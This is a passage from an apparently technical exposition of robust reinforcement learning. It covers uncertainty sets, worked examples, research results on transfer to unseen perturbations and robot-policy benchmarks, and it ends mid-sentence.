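A total-variation ball around a four-wheeled robot's nominal model can include the loss of a wheel, but the agent still doesn't know what happens next. The worst-case calculation needs the value of every state the agent could be sent to, and the robot's recorded runs contain no driving on three wheels. This problem, called support shift, arises when the worst-case kernel sends the agent to states that the nominal model never reaches and that are therefore missing from its data.

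One way to fill the gap is to assume the worst. Suppose rewards are never negative and the designers assume that a robot with three wheels earns nothing from then on. With a contamination level of δ, the worst-case future value of an action becomes

γ[ (1 − δ) E_P̂[v] + δ × 0 ] = γ(1 − δ) E_P̂[v]

This is ordinary planning with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the robot plans as if γ were 0.9801. It gives slightly less weight to the distant future, but it has no reason to slow down at a curb, because in the model every action carries the same 1% chance of disaster. It also doesn't learn to steer on three wheels. The guarantee is valid for any disturbance within the contamination level, but it covers the lost wheel only by treating everything the robot might do afterward as worthless.

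Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming access to a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. A team can start such a simulator with the vehicle on three wheels, even if a normal run would never reach that state. For recorded data, Shi and colleagues assume uniform coverage, meaning the data include every part of the state space. Either way, the agent learns the nominal model's version of three-wheeled driving, which someone must have programmed or observed.

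Under these assumptions, the choice of distance has a large effect on how much data the agent needs. For S states, A actions and a target error of ε, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a total-variation ball of radius σ, Shi and colleagues proved that the number is

SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ }

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this is 50 times fewer samples than the ordinary problem needs. The smaller discount factor in the contamination example gives a rough idea of why. A powerful adversary makes the distant future matter less, so the agent has less to learn about it. For a chi-squared ball with a radius of around 1, the requirement grows to about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is 100 times as many samples as the ordinary problem needs. A team that can collect only a limited number of samples therefore has a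 reason to prefer total variation, regardless of which disturbances its robot will meet.

### Sets that keep some of the coupling

Researchers have tried several ways to keep more realistic sets solvable. Factor models assume that a few unknown distributions w₁, …, w_r generate all the transitions:

P(· | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + u_r(s, a) w_r

The weights u are known and the factors w are uncertain. Because many states share the same factors, nature can't choose their transitions independently.

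Factor models are intractable in general, but the Bellman recursion works if rewards depend only on the current state and action. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that in this case the worst-case return is the same as for the smallest rectangular set containing the factor model. With such rewards, the next state matters only through its future value, so the version of each factor that is worst for one state is worst for all of them, and choosing the factors separately for each state would not lower the worst-case return. The market stalls are different because their rewards depend on the weather that follows, and rain is bad at one stall and good at the other.

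Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude in their slides that "non-rectangularity appears useless" for the models they could solve this way. That is fair for the guaranteed value once U is fixed. A factor model may still help designers choose a smaller U, since pooled data can be used to estimate a few shared factors more precisely than thousands of separate transitions.

Another approach, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets nature depart from the nominal kernel at most k times during a run. Suppose a robot must cross ten wet tiles, each with a nominal slip probability of 1% that nature can raise to 30%. Under a rectangular set, nature raises all ten, and the robot crosses without slipping 2.8% of the time. If nature can raise only one, the robot crosses without slipping 64% of the time.

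The recursion works again if each state also records how many departures nature has used. At every step, nature either follows the nominal kernel or uses one of its remaining departures. The uncertainty set with this limit is a special case of a k-rectangular set, which is defined for problems with a fixed number of steps. In a k-rectangular set, whatever choices nature has made at some states, at most k different sets of choices can remain for the others. An s-rectangular set has k = 1 because earlier choices never change what remains. A limit of K departures gives k = K + 1.

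The agent has to know the count, and Grand-Clément asks how it could. A robot can notice that it slipped, but it can't see whether the probability of slipping was 1% or 30%. If it doesn't slip, it has even less evidence about that probability.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, studied sets that limit the total size of the errors across the whole kernel, so a large error in one place leaves less room for error elsewhere. They showed that such a set breaks up into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, each of which can be thought of as a different way of dividing the total allowed error among states and actions. They used this to derive the first polynomial-time method for evaluating a policy over a non-rectangular set with an L1 limit, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The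 result is compatible with the theorem that only rectangular sets are tractable, because that theorem concerns Bellman recursions on the original states. Evaluating a given policy is also only half of the minimax problem, since the designers still have to find the best policy.

Zouitine and colleagues restrict how quickly the world can change, much as Liang and colleagues did for attacks on the agent. If ψ_t is the vector of physical parameters at step t, their time-constrained model requires

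‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L

When L = 0, a pendulum's mass is unknown but fixed, and when L is large enough, the adversary is as free as before. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that such a model suits a rod that slowly wears and stretches, or traffic that builds up across a town.

Oracle-TC adds the current parameters to the state, which makes the problem solvable. At each combination of state and parameters, the adversary can choose any change of size up to L, regardless of its choices at other combinations. A robust Bellman recursion therefore converges, but the resulting policy needs the current parameters, such as mass, as input. Stacked-TC instead gives the agent its previous state and action, from which it may be able to infer the parameters. Vanilla TC gives it only the current state. Without access to the parameters, there is no guarantee that the recursion converges or that a policy based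 on the current state alone can be optimal.

Zouitine and colleagues tested all three on bodies simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They added the limit on how fast parameters can change to two existing adversarial training methods, RARL and M2TD3, and compared the results with the originals and with training on randomly varied parameters. They report that their agents outperformed traditional deep robust methods when disturbances changed slowly and stayed robust on the standard tests, where the parameters don't change during a run. This supports the view that protection against impossible jumps in mass had reduced the earlier agents' performance. The designers still have to choose L, and a small L leaves out abrupt changes, such as the weight falling off the end of the rod.

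## Why a larger set does not remove the problem

If a small L leaves out the moment when the weight falls off the rod, the designers can choose a larger one. They can fix most of the model errors described so far in the same way, by widening a range, increasing a radius or adding the missing bets. This sometimes works, as with the delivery robot, which stays out of the corridor once its designers' model allows for the fire door being shut as much as 16% of the time. But the approach has limits, and the simplest one appears when designers enlarge U until it contains everything.

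### When the set contains every kernel

Suppose the designers assume nothing about either route and let the slip probability p and the chance q of a shut door both range from 0 to 1. The worst return is now −20 on the ramp and −10 in the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor. Its choice depends only on the worst outcome on each route, no matter how often the ramp is slippery or the door is shut.

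Next, the designers add theft, which can happen on either route with any probability and gives a return of −100. Both routes, and any mixture of them, now have a worst case of −100. Every policy is therefore a minimax policy, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to another.

The same thing happens in general. If U contains every kernel over the list of states, nature can send the agent to the worst state after its first action and hold it there. When rewards depend only on the current state, every policy has the worst-case return

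r(s₀) + γ r_min / (1 − γ)

where r(s₀) is the reward in the starting state and r_min is the lowest reward anywhere. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee can be at most 1 out of a possible 100 if some state pays nothing. It is still a valid guarantee, and a policy that acts at random has it too.

All policies can have the same worst-case return even when U is far from containing every possible model. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step, from which it falls back half the time. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ = 0, neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Yet the second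 action is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, its return is 4.50, compared with 2.90 for the first.

If the range had started at 0.1, the worst-case returns would have been 2.47 and 1.41, and the minimax policy would have used the better action. Extending the range down to 0 made the two worst-case returns equal.

Abate and colleagues propose a tie-breaker. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in U and better under at least one. Among the minimax policies, they choose one that no other policy dominates, which takes little more computation than robust value iteration. In the example, the chosen policy takes the second action. But the tie-breaker only applies when worst-case returns are exactly equal. If the first action also gave a bonus reward of 0.01 each time the agent used it, its worst-case return would be 0.1 instead of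 0, and the minimax policy would always choose it. At ξ = 0.25, the agent's return would then be about a third lower than it could be.

### What a larger set costs

Adding kernels to U can lower v_U but cannot raise it, since the minimum is taken over more kernels. It may also change the policy to one that can do worse in ordinary conditions. For example, raising the delivery robot's slip limit from 0.20 to 0.30 sends it to the corridor. If the real slip probability is 0.175 and the door is open, it then earns 3 per trip instead of 4.75. That loss may be worth accepting for protection against a very slippery ramp, if the ramp can get that slippery.

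Some enlargements add kernels that can't occur. Schnitzer and colleagues give an example with two independent quantities, which we can think of as the failure probabilities of two machines. The first is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second is between 0.1 and 0.3. A common shortcut is to multiply these limits to get a separate range for each of the four joint outcomes. The resulting set contains a distribution in which both machines fail 18% of the time, only the first 14%, only the second 24%, and neither 44%. The second machine then fails 42% of the time, although its limit was 30%.

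Increasing the radius of a rectangular set also pushes out its corners, where every error reaches its limit at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes rectangular sets as overly conservative because these corners are unlikely. With 100 state-action pairs, raising the limit on each error by 0.01 moves a corner by 0.1 in straight-line distance.

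A large set can also make the algorithm fail. When states are continuous, like positions and speeds, a program has to approximate the value function, and robust value iteration may then diverge. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier convergence guarantee that requires every kernel in U to keep each next state's probability below 1/γ times its nominal value. With γ = 0.99, a kernel in U could raise a 1% risk only to about 1.01%. The paper's own method does not restrict the size of U in this way, but it requires U to consist of mixtures of a short list of kernels.

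Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, measured the cost of training against larger disturbances. A simulated robot arm had to lift a cube, and they trained one agent without noise and two with random noise of different sizes. The table shows their rewards, where 1 is the noise-free agent's reward in its training environment:

| Noise in training | Test without noise | Test noise 0.01 | Test noise 0.1 |
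|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Training with a little noise had almost no downside and helped a lot at the matching noise level. Training with ten times as much noise gave lower rewards than training with a little noise in every test, even at the higher noise level used in training. The last column is weak evidence because rewards there varied by 0.15 to 0.23 around their averages. These agents also trained for average performance under random noise rather than for the worst case. An agent that fully learned to handle noise of 0.1 should do best at that level, so some of the loss probably arises because the added noise makes training harder.

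### A hidden cause that no radius accounts for

Ding and colleagues also proved that in some problems with hidden common causes, increasing the radius never leads to the right policy. In their motivating example, a self-driving car trains on roads that are busy by day and quiet at night. Brightness doesn't affect traffic, but human activity, which the car can't observe, links the two. The car may learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road, and then fail on the night of a special event.

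The proof uses a much smaller world. The state is a pair of digits, and the agent earns 1 at every step when the digits match. It starts at 00 and chooses between two actions. The result depends on a hidden cause:

| | Hidden cause absent | Hidden cause present |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | Stays at 00 and keeps earning | Moves to 10 and earns nothing more |
| Action 1 | Moves to 01 and earns nothing more | Moves to 11 and keeps earning |

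The state never changes after this first choice, and the hidden cause is always absent in training. Over a horizon of T = 100 steps, action 0 therefore earns a total reward of 100, and action 1 earns only the reward of 1 from the starting state.

Now give this problem the usual robust treatment, a total-variation ball of radius σ around each nominal transition. At every step, nature can move a share σ of the probability to a state that pays nothing. The guaranteed return of action 0 becomes

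1 + (1 − σ) + (1 − σ)² + … + (1 − σ)⁹⁹

Action 1 already leads to a state that pays nothing, so its guaranteed return stays at 1.

| Radius σ | Guaranteed return of action 0 | Guaranteed return of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 63.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the radius grows, the guarantee shrinks from 100 to 1, but the policy doesn't change. The robust agent takes action 0 at every radius below 1, just as an ordinary agent would. At a radius of 1, all policies tie.

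Suppose the hidden cause is then present 75% of the time. Action 0 earns an average of 1 + 99/4 = 25.75. An agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin earns 50.5 on average, however often the hidden cause is present. The robust agent earns 24.75 less than the coin-tosser. In general the gap is (T − 1)/4, which is at least T/8 for any horizon T of two steps or more.

This can happen even when the ball contains the shifted world, as any ball with a radius of 0.75 or more does, so the failure isn't a model error. At a radius of 0.75, the guaranteed return is 1.33 and the agent gets 25.75. But the ball also contains kernels in which both actions fail together, and the minimax calculation optimizes against those. In the real problem, the hidden cause that ruins action 0 also makes action 1 work, so tossing a coin to choose between them is a good hedge. The ball loses this link,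 much as the rectangular set allowed rain for the ice cream and sun for the umbrellas at the same time. Here the link is between two actions in the same state, so an s-rectangular set could keep it.

Ding and colleagues place the uncertainty on the hidden cause. In their formulation, the cause can be present with any frequency up to a limit σ₂, and when σ₂ is above one half, the minimax policy is to toss a coin. If the hidden cause stays absent, however, this policy earns 50.5 instead of 100.

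The theorem is stated for every σ₂ above one half and every radius of the standard ball, but the proof supports slightly less. One step uses a 75% chance of the hidden cause, which nature can choose only if σ₂ is at least 0.75. With σ₂ = 0.6 and T = 100, the robust agent's loss in this example is 9.9, below the stated minimum of 12.5. And at a radius of 1, where all policies tie, the result fails if the agent breaks the tie by choosing a coin toss or something close to it. Neither point affects the main finding, because the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss at any radius.

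### Eight tasks with broken correlations

Ding and colleagues then built eight simulated tasks, four in driving and four with a robot arm. In each, some features go together during training and the test changes how they are related. The table gives average rewards in the changed environments, on a scale where 1 is what the non-robust agent earned in the original one:

| Task | Change in the test | Non-robust | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned adversary | RSC-SAC |
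|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Busy at night, empty by day | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | Other car slows down instead of speeding up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on red | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| CarType | Fast trucks, slow motorcycles | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Cube colors swap sides | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
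| Stack | Cube and plate on opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | Dirt pattern paired with the other cube position | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door | Handle height paired with the other door distance | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The three middle methods, which are robust baselines, all did worse on Crossing than the agent with no robust training. Averaged over the eight tasks, the non-robust agent scored 0.40, the two noise methods 0.31 and 0.32, and the learned adversary 0.39. Training against one kind of disturbance gave little protection against another, though it did not always hurt, since the adversary helped on Wipe and Door. Robust training also lowered scores in the original environments, where the Gaussian-noise agent scored 0.78 on Crossing and 0.79 on CarType.

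These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because none of the three baselines was a true minimax solution. Two only added random noise to the states and didn't train against a worst case. The third trained a neural-network adversary, which may have missed the worst disturbance. Ding and colleagues also didn't repeat the eight tests with larger and larger sets. They compared noise sizes using ordinary noise, not the broken correlations.

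RSC-SAC, which was designed for this problem, averaged 0.91. During training, it replaces one feature of a recorded state with the value from another state that differs strongly in that feature but is otherwise similar. A learned model of causes and effects then predicts the next state and reward. This separates features that usually occur together, which is the same kind of change the tests make. RSC-SAC wasn't trained in the test environments, but its designers knew what kind of change to prepare for.

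Knowing this wasn't enough by itself. MoCoDA, an earlier method that also recombines parts of recorded situations, scored only 0.22 on Crossing and did poorly in the original environment too. The amount of recombination also mattered. RSC-SAC worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the training data. At 1% it gave no protection, and above 80% even disturbances of the right kind made it do badly in both the original and the changed environments.

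### Changing the shape instead of the size

Designers can sometimes get more protection from a smaller set. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) warn that a large ball-shaped uncertainty set can make a policy too cautious and a small one can make it risky. They reshape the set according to how much each physical parameter affects the agent's expected return.

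Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a particle that slides toward a target 4 units away horizontally and 3 vertically, with separate friction factors for the two directions. The best push is 0.8 horizontally and 0.6 vertically, so an error in the horizontal friction matters more. Their method therefore replaces a circle of possible errors with radius 1 with an ellipse that reaches 0.8 horizontally and 0.6 vertically. The ellipse fits inside the circle and has 48% of its area. They report better performance than earlier methods in simulations with altered physics and on a real four-legged robot. But the method can stretch the set only along parameters that are already in the model. If the designers forgot that the floor might slope, changing the shape of the set of friction errors will not add a slope to the model.

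Li and colleagues choose the shape of U another way, by using mixtures. In one of their examples, a company manages its stock under uncertain demand. The designers list a few plausible demand levels, such as low, normal and peak season, and U contains every mixture of them. This set covers a large jump in demand without covering equally large but implausible changes elsewhere. But no mixture has a higher average demand than peak season, so a record-breaking year is outside the set.

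### Radii set from data

Designers who don't know what to list may set the radius from data, so that the ball contains the distribution behind their observations with high confidence. This accounts for sampling error, but not for any difference between where they collected the data and where the agent will work.

Suppose the delivery robot's team tests the ramp in a warehouse where the robot slips 5% of the time, then sends it to a building where it slips 8% of the time. After 100 test runs with five slips, an approximate 95% interval for the slip probability p is 0.7% to 9.3%. The ramp's return is 10 − 30p, so the team promises at least 7.2, and the robot earns 7.6 in the new building. After 10,000 runs with 500 slips, the interval narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%. The team now promises almost 8.4, but the robot still earns 7.6. The promise became false because the extra data narrowed the interval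 around the warehouse's slip rate until it excluded the building's.

Ramani's bound for a planner who samples a stand-in for the real system separates these two sources of error. It limits how much more the robust policy costs on the real system than the best policy would. With at least the probability that the ball contains the stand-in's distribution μ, this extra cost is at most

[ 2ψ(ε) + β(μ_true, μ) ] × Δ / (1 − γ)

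Here ε is the radius, and β measures the distance between μ_true, the real distribution of random disturbances, and the stand-in's distribution. The function ψ converts the radius to the scale of β, and for Wasserstein distance ψ(ε) is ε. The constant Δ depends on the discount factor, the largest cost per step, and how sharply costs and next states respond to small changes.

To see how the two parts behave, suppose γ = 0.5, costs lie between 0 and 1, and a small change in the state or the disturbance changes the cost and the next state by at most the same amount. Then Δ is 8, the multiplier Δ/(1 − γ) is 16, and the total cost can't exceed 2. For a disturbance with one component, Ramani's Wasserstein radius eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, so let ε = 1/√N. Let the distance between the stand-in and the real system be 0.05.

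| Samples | Radius | Part due to sampling | Part due to the mismatch | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

With 100 samples, the bound is above 2, the largest possible total cost, so it gives no information. Increasing the number of samples to 10,000 lowers the bound considerably. After that, the mismatch makes up most of the bound, and no amount of sampling brings it below 0.8. A larger radius doesn't help either, because it increases the first part of the bound and leaves the mismatch unchanged.

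The bound is more useful for separating the errors than for predicting their size. With γ = 0.9 and the other assumptions unchanged, the multiplier is 2,000. A mismatch of 0.05 then gives a bound of at least 100, although the total cost can't exceed 10. Shrinking the Wasserstein radius also takes many more samples when disturbances have many components. With m ≥ 3 components, halving the radius takes 2^m times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many when m = 10.

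If a team knows that the Wasserstein distance between the stand-in and the real system is at most δ, it can allow for the mismatch by increasing the radius from ε to ε + δ. The ball then contains the real distribution with at least the original confidence, and the robust value is again a valid guarantee. But samples from the stand-in contain no information about δ, so the team has to get it from the real system or from knowledge of how the two differ. Ramani cites earlier work in robotics that reduced the error by letting the agent explore the real system after training. That work also showed that, without further assumptions, the error generally cannot be brought below the distance between the two distributions.

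## How trained agents fare under perturbations they were not trained for

An agent can do well in situations its guarantee doesn't cover. If the fire door is shut on one trip in a hundred, the delivery robot that relies on the corridor averages 2.87 instead of the guaranteed 3. This violates the guarantee, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. The simulation lemma and similar bounds limit how bad performance outside U can get, but finding out how bad it usually gets takes experiments.

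Researchers typically train one agent against some perturbations and another without them, then test both under perturbations that neither encountered in training. If the first agent does better, its robustness has carried over. The significance of this result depends on how far the test conditions are from the training perturbations, which varies a lot between papers.

### Unseen lengths and masses

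In an early study, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control a simulated robot while an adversary applied forces to it. These agents also coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained without an adversary.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, stayed closer to the textbook problem. For each of nine simulated tasks, they chose one physical parameter, put three values of it in U, and kept three other values for testing. The agent acted in only one of the three simulators. At each learning step, however, the program worked out the next state under all three and updated the agent toward the lowest of the three estimated values. The table shows some of the tasks:

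| Task | Parameter | Values in U | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Cheetah, running | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |

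The robust agent did better than the ordinary one in all nine tasks. None of the 27 test conditions is in the uncertainty set U, which contains three bodies per task. Three of the conditions lie between two trained values, like the 2.0-meter pole, and the other 24 lie beyond the trained range. The walker's test thighs, for example, are 40% to 60% longer than the longest in U.

The comparison put the ordinary agent at a disadvantage, though. It trained only on the smallest perturbation in U, so in the balancing task it learned with a half-meter pole and was then tested on poles at least four times as long. The robust agent had trained on poles of 1.9 and 2.1 meters. When Mankowitz and colleagues instead trained the ordinary agent on one of the longer poles, the two agents did about equally well. On the pendulum, where even the middle training value was far from the test values, the robust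 agent still did better.

Mankowitz and colleagues also varied one of the three trained values. The pendulum agent improved as the third value approached the test range. In the balancing task, the agent was nearly optimal when the third pole was close to the test lengths of 2.0 to 2.3 meters. It did worse when the third pole was 3.5 meters long, even though the test lengths were then well inside the trained range. They think the agent had probably prepared for poles too unlike the ones it met. It still did better than the ordinary agent.

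The robust agent's advantage doesn't seem to come from extra data. Training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes didn't help and sometimes hurt. Domain randomization, which trains the agent on all three bodies and averages the errors, also did clearly worse than using the lowest value.

Tessler and colleagues trained agents against adversaries that interfered with their actions, then tested them on a perturbation they had not trained for, a change in the robot's mass. In most of the simulated bodies, the agents outperformed an ordinary baseline at the new masses. They also did better with the original mass and no disturbance.

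The main exception was balancing an inverted pendulum, where the agent trained against an adversary that sometimes took over the controls did worse than the ordinarily trained agent. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task. Another possible reason is that they chose their training settings on a different body, a one-legged hopper. They chose those settings by how well the hopper performed at altered masses, so its results aren't a clean test of transfer. Results on the other bodies are a better test, because Tessler and colleagues reused the hopper's settings for them without further tuning.

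### A heavier robot may already be in the set

A change of mass sounds like a new type of perturbation, but a set of action disturbances can include it. In one version of the method of Tessler and colleagues, the executed action is always a blend of 90% of the agent's action and 10% of the adversary's. Suppose the agent drives a cart of mass m along a level track with a motor force f, and the adversary always chooses −f. The executed force is then

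0.9f − 0.1f = 0.8f

and the cart accelerates at 0.8f/m, which equals f/(1.25m). A cart that is 25% heavier would accelerate at exactly the same rate under the full force. Training against this adversary therefore covers every cart up to 25% heavier than the original, even though the simulator never changes the mass. A true minimax policy would keep its guarantee for all of these carts.

To match the effect of a cart 50% heavier, the adversary would have to reduce the executed force to 0.67f. It can't reduce it that much when the motor is at full power, so this cart is outside U. The equivalence between added mass and reduced force is only approximate for a walking robot, where extra mass changes the load on the legs as well as the acceleration.

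The random-action tests, which replaced the agent's choice with a random action with some probability, have a similar overlap. The adversary that seizes the controls could do so 10% of the time and could have chosen random actions, so that version's U already included any test with a probability of up to 10%. Some of the robustness that seems to carry over to new perturbations is therefore robustness to perturbations already in the set.

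### Attacks of another type on image classifiers

Image classifiers allow cleaner tests, because researchers can produce types of attack that clearly differ from one another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used five types. Three add a small change to the pixels, each limiting the size of the change in a different way. A fourth alters the image in the compressed form used by JPEG files, and the fifth, called elastic, warps the image slightly. Using each type at several strengths gave 32 attacks. The researchers trained classifiers against each type at several strengths, then tested every classifier against every attack.

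Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against those attacks and lowered it against all the other types. Kang and colleagues point out that a test at a single strength wouldn't have revealed this trade-off.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the same group then built a test from six attacks that a defender hadn't prepared for. The attacks include simulated fog and snow, whose details the attacker adjusts to cause the most errors. A classifier's score on an attack is its accuracy over six strengths of that attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against it achieves. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as the best one trained against the attack.

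The next table shows classifiers trained against two standard attacks. The L∞ attack limits the largest change to any pixel, and the L2 attack limits the combined size of all the changes.

| Trained against | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score against L∞ | Average score on the six held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
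| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, limit 16, and L2, limit 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Robustness carried over to the held-back attacks, on which every trained classifier in the table scored at least twice as high as the untrained one. But raising the L∞ limit from 4 to 32 increased the score against L∞ attacks by 16 points and lowered the score on the held-back attacks by 10.5. A team that tested only against L∞ attacks would have seen scores rise steadily up to a limit of 16 and missed the decline on the held-back attacks.

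Training against both L∞ and L2 attacks took twice as much compute as training against L2 alone and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which uses no adversary and randomly blends simple alterations of the training images, raised another classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images.

These scores show that stronger training against one type of attack can reduce protection against others, but they are seven years old and don't indicate how well current classifiers resist attack. Kang and colleagues also ask developers not to train on the six held-back attacks, because the score would then no longer measure performance against unforeseen attacks.

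### Robot policies in 2026

Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of a simulated running cheetah, either during both training and testing or only during testing. As the noise increased, an ordinary agent's performance fell faster if it had not been trained with the noise. Their tests of robust methods provide little evidence about transfer to new disturbances, because those agents had also encountered the test disturbances in training.

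More recent benchmarks test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. These models learn mostly from demonstrations, with no adversary and no stated uncertainty set. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 40 simulated tabletop tasks with 22 kinds of perturbation, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal runs and in 40% to 63% of perturbed ones.

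Perturbations that sound alike often had very different effects. The following figures give success under a perturbation as a percentage of the same model's normal success, averaged over the three strengths:

- OpenVLA-OFT kept at least 64% of its success when the instruction was reworded, vague or misspelled, but only 0.4% when it contained an extra, irrelevant clause.
- UniVLA kept 58% to 65% under random pixel noise, changed brightness or a shaking camera, but 2.3% under motion blur.
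- On average, the seven models kept 70% when some of their commands were lost, but 48% when their commands arrived late.

The overall drop is harder to interpret. CogACT kept about 71% of its success when it lost readings of its own arm's position, and it made little difference whether it lost a tenth of the readings or all of them. A policy that can work without these readings shouldn't lose almost a third of its success when a tenth of them are missing. Something else about the perturbed runs may therefore have lowered success in all of them. A control run with the perturbation set to zero would help test this. Comparisons between perturbations are safer, since any such effect would be common to all the perturbed runs.

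A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. Changes during the run lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average. The timing of a change could matter as much as its type. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when an object's target location was changed before the run, but only 29% when it was changed during the run. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6% success when the camera was changed before the run and 61% when it was changed partway through.

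*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests whether training on one collection of perturbations helps with another. It evaluates two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned on the original tasks and the other on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark. They succeeded 59.3% and 59.2% of the time, respectively, under changes made before the run started, and 64.3% and 63.8% under changes made during it. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data therefore gave no overall benefit, even though some of the perturbations in the two collections are probably similar. This is only one pair of models, but it is the most direct evidence of its kind among these benchmarks.

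In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a strong policy, π0.5, on demonstrations from eight training tasks and tested it on tasks left out of this fine-tuning:

| Change | π0.5 before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a different position | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Destination in a different position | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera out of calibration | 8.1 | 20.8 |
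| Robot in a different starting or current state | 78.7 | 91.7 |

Fine-tuning added about 13 points under both the robot-state and camera changes, so the large gap between the resulting scores, 91.7% for robot states and 20.8% for cameras, existed before fine-tuning. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* nevertheless concludes from these scores that learned robustness transfers well to robot-state changes and poorly to camera changes. Another model, Cosmos Policy, reached 57.1% under the camera change without this fine-tuning, so the choice of model mattered more there than the fine-tuning did.

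The five types of perturbation also seem to have been the same in training and testing, and only the tasks were new. The experiment shows that robustness to a known perturbation can carry over to a new task, most clearly for obstacles, but not that it carries over to a new type of perturbation.

The benchmark also combined perturbations that policies could handle separately. The policy π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one perturbation and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded 12.5% of the time. The success rates of four other policies also fell to between 9% and 13%.

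That similarity is suspicious. There are eight test tasks, and 12.5% is exactly one in eight, so five quite different policies would all score near this figure if the combination made seven tasks impossible and left one easy. The researchers reviewed every single-perturbation task six times but don't describe a similar review of the combinations. Other pairs caused smaller drops, with π0.5 succeeding in 17.5% and 22.9% of runs, so combined perturbations may well be a real weakness. But the largest drops could still partly result from a fault in the test.

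### A bound for an unforeseen attacker

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) proves a bound on how much worse a classifier can do when the attacker has more options than its designers assumed. For an image x, let S(x) be the set of altered versions the designers trained against, and let T(x) be the larger set the attacker actually uses, which contains S(x). Let L_S and L_T be the average losses when the attacker picks the image with the highest loss from S(x) and T(x), respectively. L_T is at least as large as L_S because every image in S(x) is also in T(x).

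The classifier first turns the image into a list of numbers called features, h(x), and a final stage then converts these into an answer. The variation of the features over T is the average, over images, of the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions:

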